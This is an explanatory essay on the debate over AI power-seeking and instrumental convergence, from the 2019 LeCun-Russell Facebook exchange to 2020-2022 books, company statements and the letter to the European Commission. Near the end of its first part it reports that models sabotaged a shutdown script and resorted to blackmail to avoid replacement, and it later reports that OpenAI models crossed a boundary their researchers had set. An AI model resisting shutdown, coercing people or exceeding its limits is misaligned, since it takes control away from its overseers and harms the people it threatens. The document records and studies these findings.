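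### LeCun's safeguards and Zador's doubts

LeCun said he understood instrumental convergence perfectly well. He thought it mattered only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He gave five answers:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has any reason to preserve itself, and people can turn it off.
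2. Nobody sensible would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without adding safeguards to it.
3. Designers would also include a way to add new terms to the objective when they saw unexpected bad behaviour, much as education and laws correct people.
4. Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and a physical attack could destroy it. A virus can kill a person without being intelligent at all.
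5. A second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

The first answer is true of a single errand, but it does not help a person the robot meets on the way to the kitchen. It also does not cover open-ended jobs such as running a company or, in Olds's example, making as much money as possible on the stock market.

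The second answer is the most important, and LeCun returned to it several times. He said that worrying about machines without safeguards was like worrying about cars without brakes. Rossi agreed that it would be odd to give a machine the power to kill without teaching it that coffee is not worth a life. In the table's terms, both expected someone to subtract the 10 points.

Richard Mallah, of the Future of Life Institute, replied that there are too many such exceptions to write down, and that companies have strong reasons to sell a product before getting the exceptions right. For example, if the coffee robot's designers add a penalty for the button but forget about the lock on the kitchen door, the robot still earns the full reward of 1 by locking the person out. The designers can add a second penalty, but the robot will look for whatever they have missed. If the orthogonality thesis is right,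 understanding what the designers meant would not stop it.

LeCun and Russell then argued about whether people actually make mistakes of this kind, both citing Facebook. LeCun said that people correct side effects when they appear. He noted that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell answered that this supported his own point, because Facebook's designers had still given the wrong objective to a platform that was not especially intelligent but reached billions of people.

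LeCun's Facebook example shows that people can correct a bad objective and, as Russell pointed out, that competent engineers can choose one. It doesn't show whether correction would still work on a system with both a reason and the ability to prevent it. LeCun thought correcting a machine would be much easier than correcting people, because engineers can directly change its objective. He also said that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell offered climate change as a counterexample, since nobody created fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity.

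LeCun had first suggested a machine to defend against other AI systems in a 2016 post, which he marked as not really serious. Muehlhauser (2016), *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, reprints the post. Because of that label, Muehlhauser did not respond to the idea. He objected only that LeCun was arguing against malevolent machines, which nobody Muehlhauser knew was worried about. In 2019 LeCun gave the idea as his fifth answer. Russell found it "frankly terrifying" and compared it to the gun lobby's position. LeCun replied that the defensive machines would be more like police than soldiers, with authority only over other AI systems.

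A chess program can beat any person despite having much narrower abilities, but chess has fixed rules. Stopping a general system that can choose where and how to act may itself require general abilities. The guardian system would also need a correctly specified objective, which is the original problem.

Zador instead doubted that pressing the button would be the best plan in any realistic situation. He argued that a robot that was not all-powerful would risk retaliation, perhaps from robots built to protect people, while an all-powerful one could survive in countless other ways, such as by putting a force field around its off switch. He compared killing people to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is a correct but unnatural solution.

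He had a good case against the scenario in which the machine kills people, and the 3 per cent row in the table shows why it matters. His force field, however, supports most of Russell's argument. A machine that nobody can ever switch off has permanently taken control away from people, even if it never hurts anyone, and Russell replied that this was one of the outcomes he wanted to avoid. Zador agreed that aligning AI with human values was important and unsolved. He thought that talk of killer robots distracted from more serious problems, though he accepted that it might serve as a metaphor for them.

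### Bengio's position and Russell's remedy

Bengio acted as a moderator for much of the thread. After summarising both sides, he said that the main question was whether people could handle misaligned objectives. He was not sure they could, but thought it reasonable to expect that they would learn to. He suspected that a 99.9 per cent probability of success would satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell.

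The 99.9 per cent figure, which he did not offer as an estimate, shows how people can agree about a risk but disagree about what to do. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone alive in 2019 equals about 7.7 million expected deaths. Someone could reasonably call that chance remote and still want a large research programme to reduce it.

Bengio shared LeCun's dislike of Terminator stories and did not expect such machines soon. He agreed that people have more control over a machine's objective than over each other's. But he could not rule out systems clever enough to defeat attempts to set safe objectives. When LeCun suggested using equally powerful AI to set them, Bengio replied that the learned critics which researchers already use in training tend to be biased. He also worried about misuse, since one greedy or foolish person might release a dangerous system without any superintelligence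 being involved. As systems and organisations become more powerful, he added, exploiting a flawed rule becomes easier and the damage grows, which leaves less time to react. (He became much more alarmed in 2023, and LeCun did not.)

Near the end, LeCun said he thought everyone accepted that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought the disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building a system that was badly designed, impossible to modify and powerful enough to threaten humanity.

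Russell wanted to stop building machines with fixed objectives altogether. He and three colleagues had already worked out an alternative. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studied a robot that tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. Suppose the robot has a plan that it thinks has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. If it acts without asking her, the expected value is 6 − 4 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it proposes the plan and leaves her free to switch it off, and she knows which case is true, she will stop the bad plan and allow the good one, for an expected value of 6. The robot therefore keeps its off switch working, because her decision gives it information about what she wants.

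The incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more certain or the person less reliable. In this example it disappears if she chooses wrongly 40 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should probably not let the toddler switch it off. They also assume that the robot is trying to serve the person's interests, and getting a real system to do that is a large part of the alignment problem. Bengio liked the approach. LeCun replied that designing good objectives was a problem of law, economics and ethics, and had little to do with AI as such.

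### What the mathematics can settle

Alex Turner, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, had spent that summer trying to prove instrumental convergence, and was not ready when the argument began. More than a year later he reviewed the exchange and found it badly confused. He thought neither side had seen how much an AI's incentive to seek power depends on the environment and on the reward function, the rule that assigns a reward to each state. In his view, they should have asked how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, given a particular environment and one's beliefs about the agent's objective. He usually agreed with Russell and Bengio, but thought the article had raised one good question: if people choose the objective, why would they choose one that rewards seeking power?

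His own result came out that December in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which cites both the article and the Facebook thread as examples of the view that such fears come from treating machines like people. Their method is to take any reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each action. If an agent can settle permanently in any one of four states, one of which is being shut down, and the four rewards are all different, shutdown is the best state in only a quarter of the shuffles. With a thousand other places to settle, it is best in one shuffle out of 1,001. In Pac-Man, most reward functions favour staying alive, including the many that have nothing to do with the game's normal score.

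This supports Russell's claim that avoiding shutdown does not require a survival instinct, but for "most goals" rather than his "any goal". The theorem covers only agents that act optimally in finite environments that they can fully observe, and no real system meets those conditions. "Most" also counts every shuffle of a reward function equally, while designers do not choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and they only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense. Turner later decided that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study, because training a system with rewards does not necessarily make it pursue reward. In 2022 he and Prasad Tadepalli published a sequel that did not require optimal behaviour.

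Philosophers have since examined how far the theorem applies. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue it whatever the consequences. Money would help most people reach their goals, but most would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. Rossi had made much the same point about the coffee example.

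Thorstad also objects to counting states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. Turner's theorem implies that most reward functions would favour entering the network. If real agents would enter it, the danger is easy to remove. If a clever agent would instead stay out because it sees that all the sheep-counting states are equally dull, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do. This seems a serious problem for any argument that forecasts directly from the theorem.

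In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most final goals, but shows that one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without already knowing what the agent wants. The idea is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, so it may be more informative about the superintelligent machines that LeCun considered too remote to discuss than about coffee-fetching robots.

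Russell was right that self-preservation can follow from an objective that does not mention it, and *Don't Fear the Terminator* had overlooked this. The mathematics settles little else in the Facebook argument. LeCun claimed that designers would add adequate safeguards and Russell claimed that they would not, but these are predictions about engineering, which a proof about a toy world cannot test.

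LeCun also thought the debate was premature. He said that until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous, intelligent machine, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". Systems of the time, he said, were trained in advance and then carried out their tasks without pursuing any objective. That description is now out of date, as Tarsney describes language models embedded in software that makes plans and carries them out. But even in 2019, a long delay before such machines arrived did not settle whether to start work on the risks. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article drawn from his new book *Human Compatible*, Russell asked whether people who discovered an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069 would wait until 2068 to start work. The comparison is fair about preparation time, although an asteroid's path is far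 easier to calculate than the future of AI.

### Reception and later tests

The debate received some press coverage. The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019), published on 10 October, introduced the subject as whether AI will "rise up and murder us all". But it explained instrumental convergence correctly and reproduced Russell's example and all five of LeCun's answers. It also quoted the AI critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who compared the concern to people in the fourteenth century worrying about traffic accidents when they needed better hygiene. The article ended by asking how much effort to spend on a problem that had almost no chance of occurring according to "many expert estimates", none of which it gave.

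Alignment researchers were pleased that the argument had happened in public but mostly unimpressed by its quality. One commenter on *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* valued it as a record of unworried experts' belief that alignment would be easy and that other controls could cover any gaps. Others noticed that LeCun's answers resembled their own research on limited tasks, correctable systems, confinement and the use of AI to supervise AI, but thought that all of these were hard. Some saw a clash of working habits, since LeCun had succeeded by building things and fixing what went wrong, while Russell wanted a theory first. Turner doubted that anyone had changed their mind.

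Researchers have since tested some of these claims on real models. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, gave language models simple problems to solve and warned them that a script would shut them down before they had finished. Several models sometimes sabotaged the script even when told not to interfere with it, up to 97 per cent of the time, and the rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, let models read a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, in a scenario designed to leave them few alternatives. By contrast, when Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it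 refused on moral grounds, though a model's answer to a question is weaker evidence than its behaviour. The sabotage counts against LeCun's view that machines will not protect themselves unless someone builds in the instinct. It counts less against his faith in safeguards, because an instruction in a prompt is a weak safeguard. It also does not fully confirm Russell's explanation. These models learned from human writing, which is full of characters who fight to stay alive, and may have been imitating them.

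## 2020 to 2022: authors, AI companies and sceptical researchers

### Books, lectures and essays

Russell's *Human Compatible* came out in October 2019, within a fortnight of the argument on Facebook. He blamed what he called the standard model of AI, in which engineers build a machine good at optimising and give it a fixed objective. If they leave out something people care about, a better optimiser does more damage. In *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast with the Harvard psychologist Pinker, he accepted some responsibility for this approach because the first three editions of his own textbook had taught it.

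His remedy was a machine that is uncertain about people's preferences and learns them from what people do, a general version of the robot that leaves its off switch working. He admitted that this design could also fail. People's preferences change, so a machine might find it easier to alter them than to satisfy them, and nobody knows exactly how much of that influence is acceptable.

Ian Sample, in The Guardian, thought Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* the most important book on AI of 2019. In Nature, David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute was unconvinced that machines would ever become a second intelligent species. Russell reached a larger audience in December 2021, when the BBC broadcast his four Reith Lectures. Only the first and last were about controlling superhuman machines; the second was about weapons and the third about jobs.

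In 2020 Russell was less pessimistic than his reputation suggests. He told Pinker that he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because he expected early warnings that would lead people to make the technology safe or restrict it. He was fairly confident that superintelligence would arrive by the end of the century, later than most AI experts expected. He has since spoken more strongly, for example in NDTV's *Significant Chance Of Causing Human Extinction*.

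Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who had signed the 2015 letter, estimated in *The Precipice* (March 2020) a one in ten chance that misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He put the risk from all causes together at one in six. AI was the largest single risk on his list, well ahead of engineered pandemics at one in thirty and nuclear war at about one in a thousand.

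Ord explained in an interview that he thought there was roughly an even chance that people would build something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they did, a one in five chance that they would lose control of their future, which gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 10 per cent. Both inputs are personal judgements. He warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means anything from about 3 to 30 per cent. He had already factored in a serious effort by humanity to reduce the risks. The book appeared just as countries were going into lockdown, which probably helped a book about neglected catastrophes find sympathetic readers.

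Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (October 2020) is closer to reporting. Christian, an American science writer, described photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas, and a program meant to win a boat race that instead went round in circles collecting points. He treated both as failures to get a machine to do what its makers meant. He gave no probability of catastrophe, and readers who disliked talk of extinction could accept nearly all of the book. The columnist Ezra Klein called it the best book he had read on the technical and moral questions of AI.

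Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in a series of blog posts from July 2021, *The Most Important Century*, that AI might soon automate scientific research, and that this could make this century the most important in human history. He put the chance of such AI at more than 10 per cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He thought one possible result was a civilisation run by misaligned machines. He was unsure what would help, so he ended the series by calling for vigilance rather than action.

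The posts circulated mainly within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, but Klein also interviewed Karnofsky for the New York Times. Karnofsky had close ties to the industry. He had sat on OpenAI's board, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, had just helped to found Anthropic.

### What the companies put in writing

Sam Altman published the bluntest warning from any head of an AI company in February 2015, before OpenAI was founded. He was then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. His blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, described superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to appear but less likely to kill everyone. Like Bostrom, whose book he recommended, he expected the danger to come from indifference, not malice, and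 compared it to people washing their hands without wishing the bacteria any harm. He wrote that people might not be able to survive such machines.

Altman gave no probability and thought it was hard to have a strong opinion about whether the machines were ten or a hundred years away. In a second post, he asked governments to monitor the most advanced developers and require safeguards. He thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially" Dario Amodei, who later became chief executive of Anthropic. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI that December.

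OpenAI's official language was calmer. Its 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI feared that the last stage of development would become a race that left too little time for safety. It made the unusual promise that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help that project. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would decide which rivals shared its values. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, did not repeat the promise, though he expected periods when OpenAI would have to solve serious safety problems with governments and other developers before going further.

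Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic at the start of 2021. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first $124 million of investment that May, it described research to make AI systems more reliable, interpretable and steerable. A reader new to the field could have missed any connection to existential risk. But the lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, had funded work on existential risk for years and probably did not invest for the sake of reliability alone. The company's later *Making AI systems you can rely on* is more direct and refers to "unprecedented risks to humanity".

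Only OpenAI published a detailed plan, in August 2022. In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu described three stages:

1. People rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. People already preferred InstructGPT, a model trained this way, to one a hundred times larger.
2. AI systems help people to judge work that is too difficult for them to judge alone. When a model wrote critical comments on summaries, people found 50 per cent more flaws.
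3. AI systems take over most alignment research, and people check the results. Leike and his colleagues believed that checking such research is much easier than producing it.

The three researchers listed the plan's weaknesses. They knew of no method that would keep working indefinitely as systems improved. They also admitted that the least capable model able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use, in which case the third stage would fail.

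| Document | Wording about danger | Refers to human extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's blog post, 2015 | "greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | Yes |
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | A race "without time for adequate safety precautions" | No |
| Anthropic's funding announcement, 2021 | None beyond a general aim of safety | No |
| OpenAI's alignment plan, 2022 | "substantial risks to humanity" | No |

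The companies' milder wording is poor evidence of what people inside them believed. Altman's post shows that a founder could fear extinction while his company wrote only about safety, and the need to hire and raise money may also have softened what companies published. Critics later suspected AI companies of using talk of extinction as advertising, but these documents offer little evidence that they did so before 2023.

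In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, published in August 2022, the OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton estimated that the company had about 100 researchers working on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. He had no survey data, but his strong impression was that most employees had not joined mainly to reduce existential risk.

### How far away the machines were

In May 2020 Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's head of AI, responded on Twitter to a CNBC article about Musk's reputation among AI researchers. He said that Musk spoke about AI without understanding it, and that nobody was anywhere near matching human intelligence. In a further tweet, which The Next Web reprinted, he called AGI "a meaningless concept" and said that Musk's talk of machines taking over distracted from real issues such as fairness. According to Fox News, Musk replied, "Facebook sucks".

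Pesenti's first two claims do not fit together well, since nobody can be near to or far from something meaningless. OpenAI's definition of AGI left some cases unclear, but people could at least argue about how much valuable work a machine could do. "Nowhere near" was a reasonable description at the time, but it no longer is. Two weeks after Pesenti's claims, OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many tasks from a few examples, and as of late 2026 AI agents often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more.

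Etzioni had made a more careful version of the same case that February in MIT Technology Review. He proposed watching for "canaries", abilities whose appearance would warn that human-level AI was approaching, as a collapsing canary once warned miners of gas. He rejected the full Turing test, in which a machine passes for human in conversation, because it would come too late. He also rejected victories at games such as Go, since human engineers had done most of the work of framing the problem. That left four signs:

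| Sign | What Etzioni wanted to see | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Formulating learning problems | A machine that decides what to learn, sets targets and gathers the data | Partly met |
| Self-driving cars | Human-level driving, including in unusual situations | Partly met: driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, within set areas |
| AI doctors | Interviewing patients, considering complications, consulting colleagues | Partly met |
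| A limited Turing test | A substantive conversation on a rich topic | Met |

The conversational sign appeared first. Etzioni had told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy would not fit into his carry-on because "it" was too large, and Alexa had no answer. Current chatbots handle such sentences easily. In medicine, Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026 that an AI in Utah had begun to issue acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, though only from a short list of creams and similar treatments. AI systems also do a growing share of research at the leading laboratories. But when Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on its own work that November, they tended to reuse existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings, so the research sign is incomplete.

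Etzioni's conclusion also depended on the claim that once a canary collapsed there would be "ample time" to design off switches and decide what AI must never do. An alignment researcher's line-by-line reply, *Response to Oren Etzioni’s “How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization”*, accepted several of the signs and agreed that the first was probably more than ten years away. But it argued that if the signs meant human-level AI was close, that would be a bad time to begin work that might take many years. The reply, written in early 2020 as Covid-19 was spreading, compared the plan to refusing to fund disease control until an epidemic had started.

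Events so far support the reply. Years after chatbots met the conversational sign, methods for aligning and monitoring AI systems are still imperfect, and in the shutdown experiments of 2025 several models sabotaged the script meant to stop them. However, three of Etzioni's signs have not been fully met, so some of the time he expected may remain. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), who were more worried than Etzioni, turned his idea into a method for identifying warning signs, both of progress towards high-level machine intelligence and of AI that could undermine democracy.

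Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, wanted to know why people kept expecting advanced AI too soon. She had plenty of examples. In 2016 Business Insider had promised ten million self-driving cars by 2020, and in 2019 Musk had promised a million within a year. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, blamed four fallacies:

1. *Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence.* People treat success at one task as a step towards success at everything. She borrowed a comparison from the engineer Stuart Dreyfus: the first monkey to climb a tree was not making progress towards the Moon.
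2. *Easy things are easy and hard things are hard.* Machines often find chess easier than walking along a crowded pavement, because people are unaware of how much their own perception and movement involve. DeepMind called Go one of the most challenging domains, but charades would have been far harder for its program.
3. *Wishful mnemonics.* Researchers describe programs with words such as "learn", "understand" and "goal", and then believe the words. They do the same with tests, so that a program which exploits statistical shortcuts can beat people at "reading comprehension".
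4. *Intelligence is all in the brain.* Mitchell cited evidence that human thought depends on the body and the emotions, which most AI research ignored.

The fourth is Mitchell's main argument against existential risk. Russell had imagined a climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide to its old level by eliminating people. Mitchell objected that this machine and Bostrom's paperclip maker are brilliant planners without common sense. In people, intelligence is closely connected with emotion, a sense of self and an everyday understanding of the world, and she saw no evidence that anyone could separate them.

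Altman had answered part of Mitchell's objection in 2015. He complained that people redefine intelligence whenever a program succeeds, and suggested that human intelligence might be a combination of "cheap tricks". When Pinker raised the same objection, Russell avoided the word "intelligence" and proposed talking about a "superoptimizer", a machine extremely good at achieving objectives whether or not anyone would call it wise.

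Mitchell's argument about the second fallacy has held up best. In May 2026, as The Decoder reported, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture in geometry that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Yet in a test that November by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the best language model succeeded in only 61 of 100 attempts to make a simulated humanoid robot carry out a task. Her argument about the first fallacy looks weaker, because systems trained mainly to predict text have proved useful for programming, mathematics and much else. The same systems picked up a lot of common sense without having bodies. This counts against her view of what machines need, but it also makes an AI controlling the climate less likely to kill people through a misunderstanding, since current models' common sense includes the fact that people want to live. Whether a system acts on that knowledge is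 a separate question, which the orthogonality thesis addresses.

Pinker had a more basic doubt about the idea of superintelligence. He told Russell that in many discussions one could replace "superintelligence" with "magic" and the sentence would read the same. He did not think there was a single quantity that a squirrel has a little of, a person has more of, and a machine could have even more of. Russell agreed that there was no single scale. He pointed out that chimpanzees have better short-term memories than people, but their future still depends on people.

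Russell used Go to explain how a machine might become superhuman in general. A Go program sees the whole board, knows all the rules, and chooses among a few hundred moves in a game of a few hundred turns. In the real world much is hidden, the rules have to be learned, and a plan lasting years involves trillions of muscle movements. Researchers relax these restrictions one at a time. If they can remove them all without making the decisions worse, they will have a machine that plans better than people in every setting, without anyone having defined intelligence. Russell himself said this was an argument about what is conceivable, but research since then has gone some way in this direction.

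### Objections that do not depend on capability

The sceptics' other arguments did not depend on superintelligence being far off. Pinker, like LeCun, thought that many stories of AI takeover confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. He also denied that every intelligent system must protect itself. An iPhone, for example, does not resist when its owner drops it into the toilet, and a bee dies when it stings to defend its colony. Russell replied that nobody serious was worried about a will to dominate. His own view was that survival is only a means to other goals. The phone has no goals to pursue, so it is not a counterexample, and the bee is a fair illustration of his view because it protects itself only as long as that serves the colony best.

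Pinker then attacked the stories in which a machine causes a disaster as a side effect, which he thought required both the designers and the machine to be idiotic. He argued that engineers do not design a car only to go from A to B as fast as possible; they also fit brakes, a steering wheel and a catalytic converter. He quoted Russell's own remark that nobody talks about building bridges that don't fall down, because that is what building bridges means.

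Russell called the contrast between one goal and many "a complete red herring". However many goals the designers list, the result is a single ranking of possible futures, and the machine will push anything missing from the list to an extreme if that helps achieve the listed goals. Suppose a city asks a machine to divide 100 acres. The objective gives 5 points an acre for hospitals, up to 10 acres, and 3 points an acre for housing, but the designers forget parks. The machine's best plan is 10 acres of hospitals, 90 of housing and no parks. Russell's own example was the colour of the sky, which nobody would think to list but most people would be upset to see changed.

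The argument is sound when the forgotten thing competes with something on the list and the machine optimises hard. But it does not show that the damage would be existential, because that would also require the machine to have a great deal of power. Pinker's most persistent question was who would give it that power without testing it first.

Russell doubted that testing could provide much assurance. He cited Intel, which had tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still sold it with an error in division (he misremembered it as multiplication). Testing a very capable AI system is harder, because its effects depend on how the whole world responds.

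Pinker and Russell could each find support in a more recent incident. Fortune (2026) discussed a breach involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's models crossed a boundary their researchers had set. An expert the magazine interviewed thought the models were trying to complete a task people had given them, in a way the researchers had not anticipated, rather than pursuing goals of their own. OpenAI was able to shut them down, as Pinker would expect of competent engineers. The models' behaviour was very close to what Russell described, since his argument never required a machine to invent its own goals.

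Etzioni and Pinker objected to arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. Pinker asked whether people should also prepare for the evolution of toxic killer gerbils, since the chance is not quite zero. Etzioni compared the reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a person believes in God because even a small chance of eternal hell outweighs everything else. He pointed out that one could equally imagine a god who sends Christians to hell, so the same reasoning supports opposite conclusions.

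They were right about arguments that rest on very small probabilities, but most of the advocates they were answering did not need such an argument. Ord put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI at one in ten. The reply to Etzioni noted that people fasten seat belts and insure their houses against events far less likely than that. Russell asked whether Pinker would be so relaxed if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding killer gerbils. The two sides disagree about how large the probability is, and ridiculing very small numbers does not help to estimate it.

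Pesenti, Etzioni and Pinker all thought that the warnings took attention from more urgent problems. Etzioni named employment and discrimination in criminal sentencing and credit scoring. Pinker worried that clever people would waste their talent on exotic scenarios while climate change, nuclear war and pandemics were still unsolved. Christian's book is a partial answer to this objection, because if biased software and runaway optimisers share a cause, some of the same research helps with both. Ord had put engineered pandemics second on his list of risks. By Hilton's count, OpenAI had only about 30 people working on alignment in 2022, so the problem was not yet absorbing much of the world's talent. But AI risk would still compete with other problems for limited money and political attention, even as AI became more capable.

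Pinker also feared that alarm would deprive people of the benefits of AI, as he thought it had with nuclear power. He argued that the Chernobyl accident killed far fewer people than burning fossil fuels does, yet frightened countries gave up a technology that could have slowed climate change. Russell agreed that the loss was enormous but blamed the nuclear industry for paying too little attention to the risks and assuring everyone that nothing could go wrong. He expected people to lose the benefits of AI for the same reason.

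## 2020 to 2022: an open letter to the European Commission and what governments wrote

In February 2020 the European Commission, which drafts the European Union's laws, published a plan for regulating AI, the *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, and invited the public to comment. The white paper proposed strict rules only for "high-risk" applications. An application would generally count as high-risk only if it was used in a risky sector, such as healthcare or transport, and in a way likely to cause serious harm. A hospital's appointment system, for example, would meet the first condition but normally not the second. High-risk systems would have to meet standards for training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight.

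The Commission wanted the rules to leave room for further developments, but its test assumed that each AI system has a particular use. It also stated that humans "determine and programme the goals" of AI systems. Russell would have agreed, but he saw this as the problem because people leave things out when they specify goals.

### The letter of June 2020

The Future of Life Institute replied on 14 June, the last day of the consultation. Its *Foresight in AI Regulation Open Letter* (2020) was the main open letter on AI that existential-risk campaigners organised between 2020 and 2022. The signers thought that policy choices over the next decade would shape AI as early choices had shaped the internet. They admitted that nobody could forecast exactly how fast AI would advance, but thought it easy to predict that it would. They therefore asked the Commission to write laws for the systems of 2020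 and for future ones, which they expected to be more capable, more flexible and "more general". They also asked it to resist companies and think tanks that would try to weaken the rules.

The signers proposed no specific rule and gave no date or probability. Like the 2015 letter, this one does not contain the words "extinction", "existential" or "superintelligence". Its examples are recommendation software, online systems that mediate between people, and programs that replace or impersonate them.

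The Future of Life Institute also sent the Commission a longer submission, *Additional Comments on the “White Paper”* (2020), with ten recommendations, mostly about product safety and consumer law. Several concern products that keep learning after they are sold. One example is cleaning robots that learn the habits of each office, such as how long to leave a half-full coffee cup on the counter. Over time the robots may all behave differently, and the results of safety tests done before the sale may no longer hold for any of them. The institute wanted regulators to repeat such tests.

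The submission comes closest to the existential argument in its pages on risk. The institute pointed out that a system can cause harm by achieving its goal too well, and quoted a warning in draft US government guidance that an AI system's pursuit of its goals might diverge from what people originally intended. The institute also recommended replacing the Commission's two levels of risk with several, with a ban at the highest level, partly because "a lack of human control" might one day make bans necessary.

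Other researchers concerned with long-term risk were similarly restrained. In *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI*, Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020) urged the Commission not to weaken its plan. They wanted the rules to also cover suppliers of multi-purpose AI components, and they wanted developers to record how much computing power they used. They mentioned advanced systems that are hard to understand and control, but only in a long list that also included addictive apps and biased hiring. GovAI, a research group then at Oxford, wrote about trust, accidents and misuse in its *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*.

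Many of these people had discussed extinction openly elsewhere, so they probably left it out deliberately, thinking that officials drafting product law would find it easy to dismiss. The drawback was that an official who read only the letter could not have learned what its organisers feared most.

### Who signed it

Over 120 people signed the letter, according to the institute's *FLI June, 2020 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2020). That is far fewer than in 2015, but almost all were academics. Bengio, Russell, Bart Selman, Toby Walsh, Tegmark and Tallinn signed again. Other well-known researchers who signed included Anca Dragan and Leslie Kaelbling, who works on robotics at MIT.

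Most of the other signatories were academics at European universities, many of them professors of computer science with no obvious connection to existential risk. A smaller group worked at the research centres in Cambridge and Oxford that study it. Alex Turner, who had just published his theorem on power-seeking, also signed, as did Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author on *The Off-Switch Game*.

Nobody signed as an employee of OpenAI, DeepMind, Google or Facebook, although DeepMind's founders and LeCun had signed the 2015 open letter. Company staff could not easily have signed a letter that warned about corporate lobbying.

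The letter received little press coverage. Politico's AI newsletter mentioned it, and Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, interviewed Walsh for an article about Silicon Valley trying to weaken European rules. The article also quoted Google's and Microsoft's submissions, which asked for flexibility and for space for "positive uses of AI".

### Atkinson's rebuttal

Three weeks later, Robert Atkinson brought up the Terminator in *EU Policymakers Should Ignore AI Concern Trolls* (2020), where he accused the letter's signers of posing as friends of AI to hold it back. His think tank, ITIF, had given its Luddite Award to AI "alarmists" in 2016.

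He had little evidence for this. The signers supported rules for high-risk applications, as the Commission itself had proposed, and many of them had spent their careers building AI. But he was right that the institute was mainly interested in existential threats, and the letter gave no hint of this interest.

Atkinson thought the odds of AI becoming anywhere near intelligent in the foreseeable future were "extremely low". He quoted Gary Marcus, who had written that the best models exploit accidental patterns in data instead of learning meaning, and Pedro Domingos, who had written that computers have no common sense. This was a fair description of most systems people had used by then, but a poor forecast. OpenAI had published GPT-3 less than six weeks earlier. The signers' only prediction, that progress would continue, was correct.

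He added that if AI did advance quickly, everyone should be pleased, and that people who really thought it a threat should ask governments to stop funding university research on it. The second claim does not follow, because someone can want new medicines tested without wanting to close the laboratories that develop them. His argument is stronger against people who think nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe, and some of the signers did later call for a pause.

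Atkinson argued that technology has destroyed particular jobs for centuries while making people richer and raising total employment. He was right about the history, but the signers had asked how governments should deal with software that replaces people, and had not predicted mass unemployment. He also complained that none of them did hard, low-paid work such as picking crops, but that has no bearing on whether they were right.

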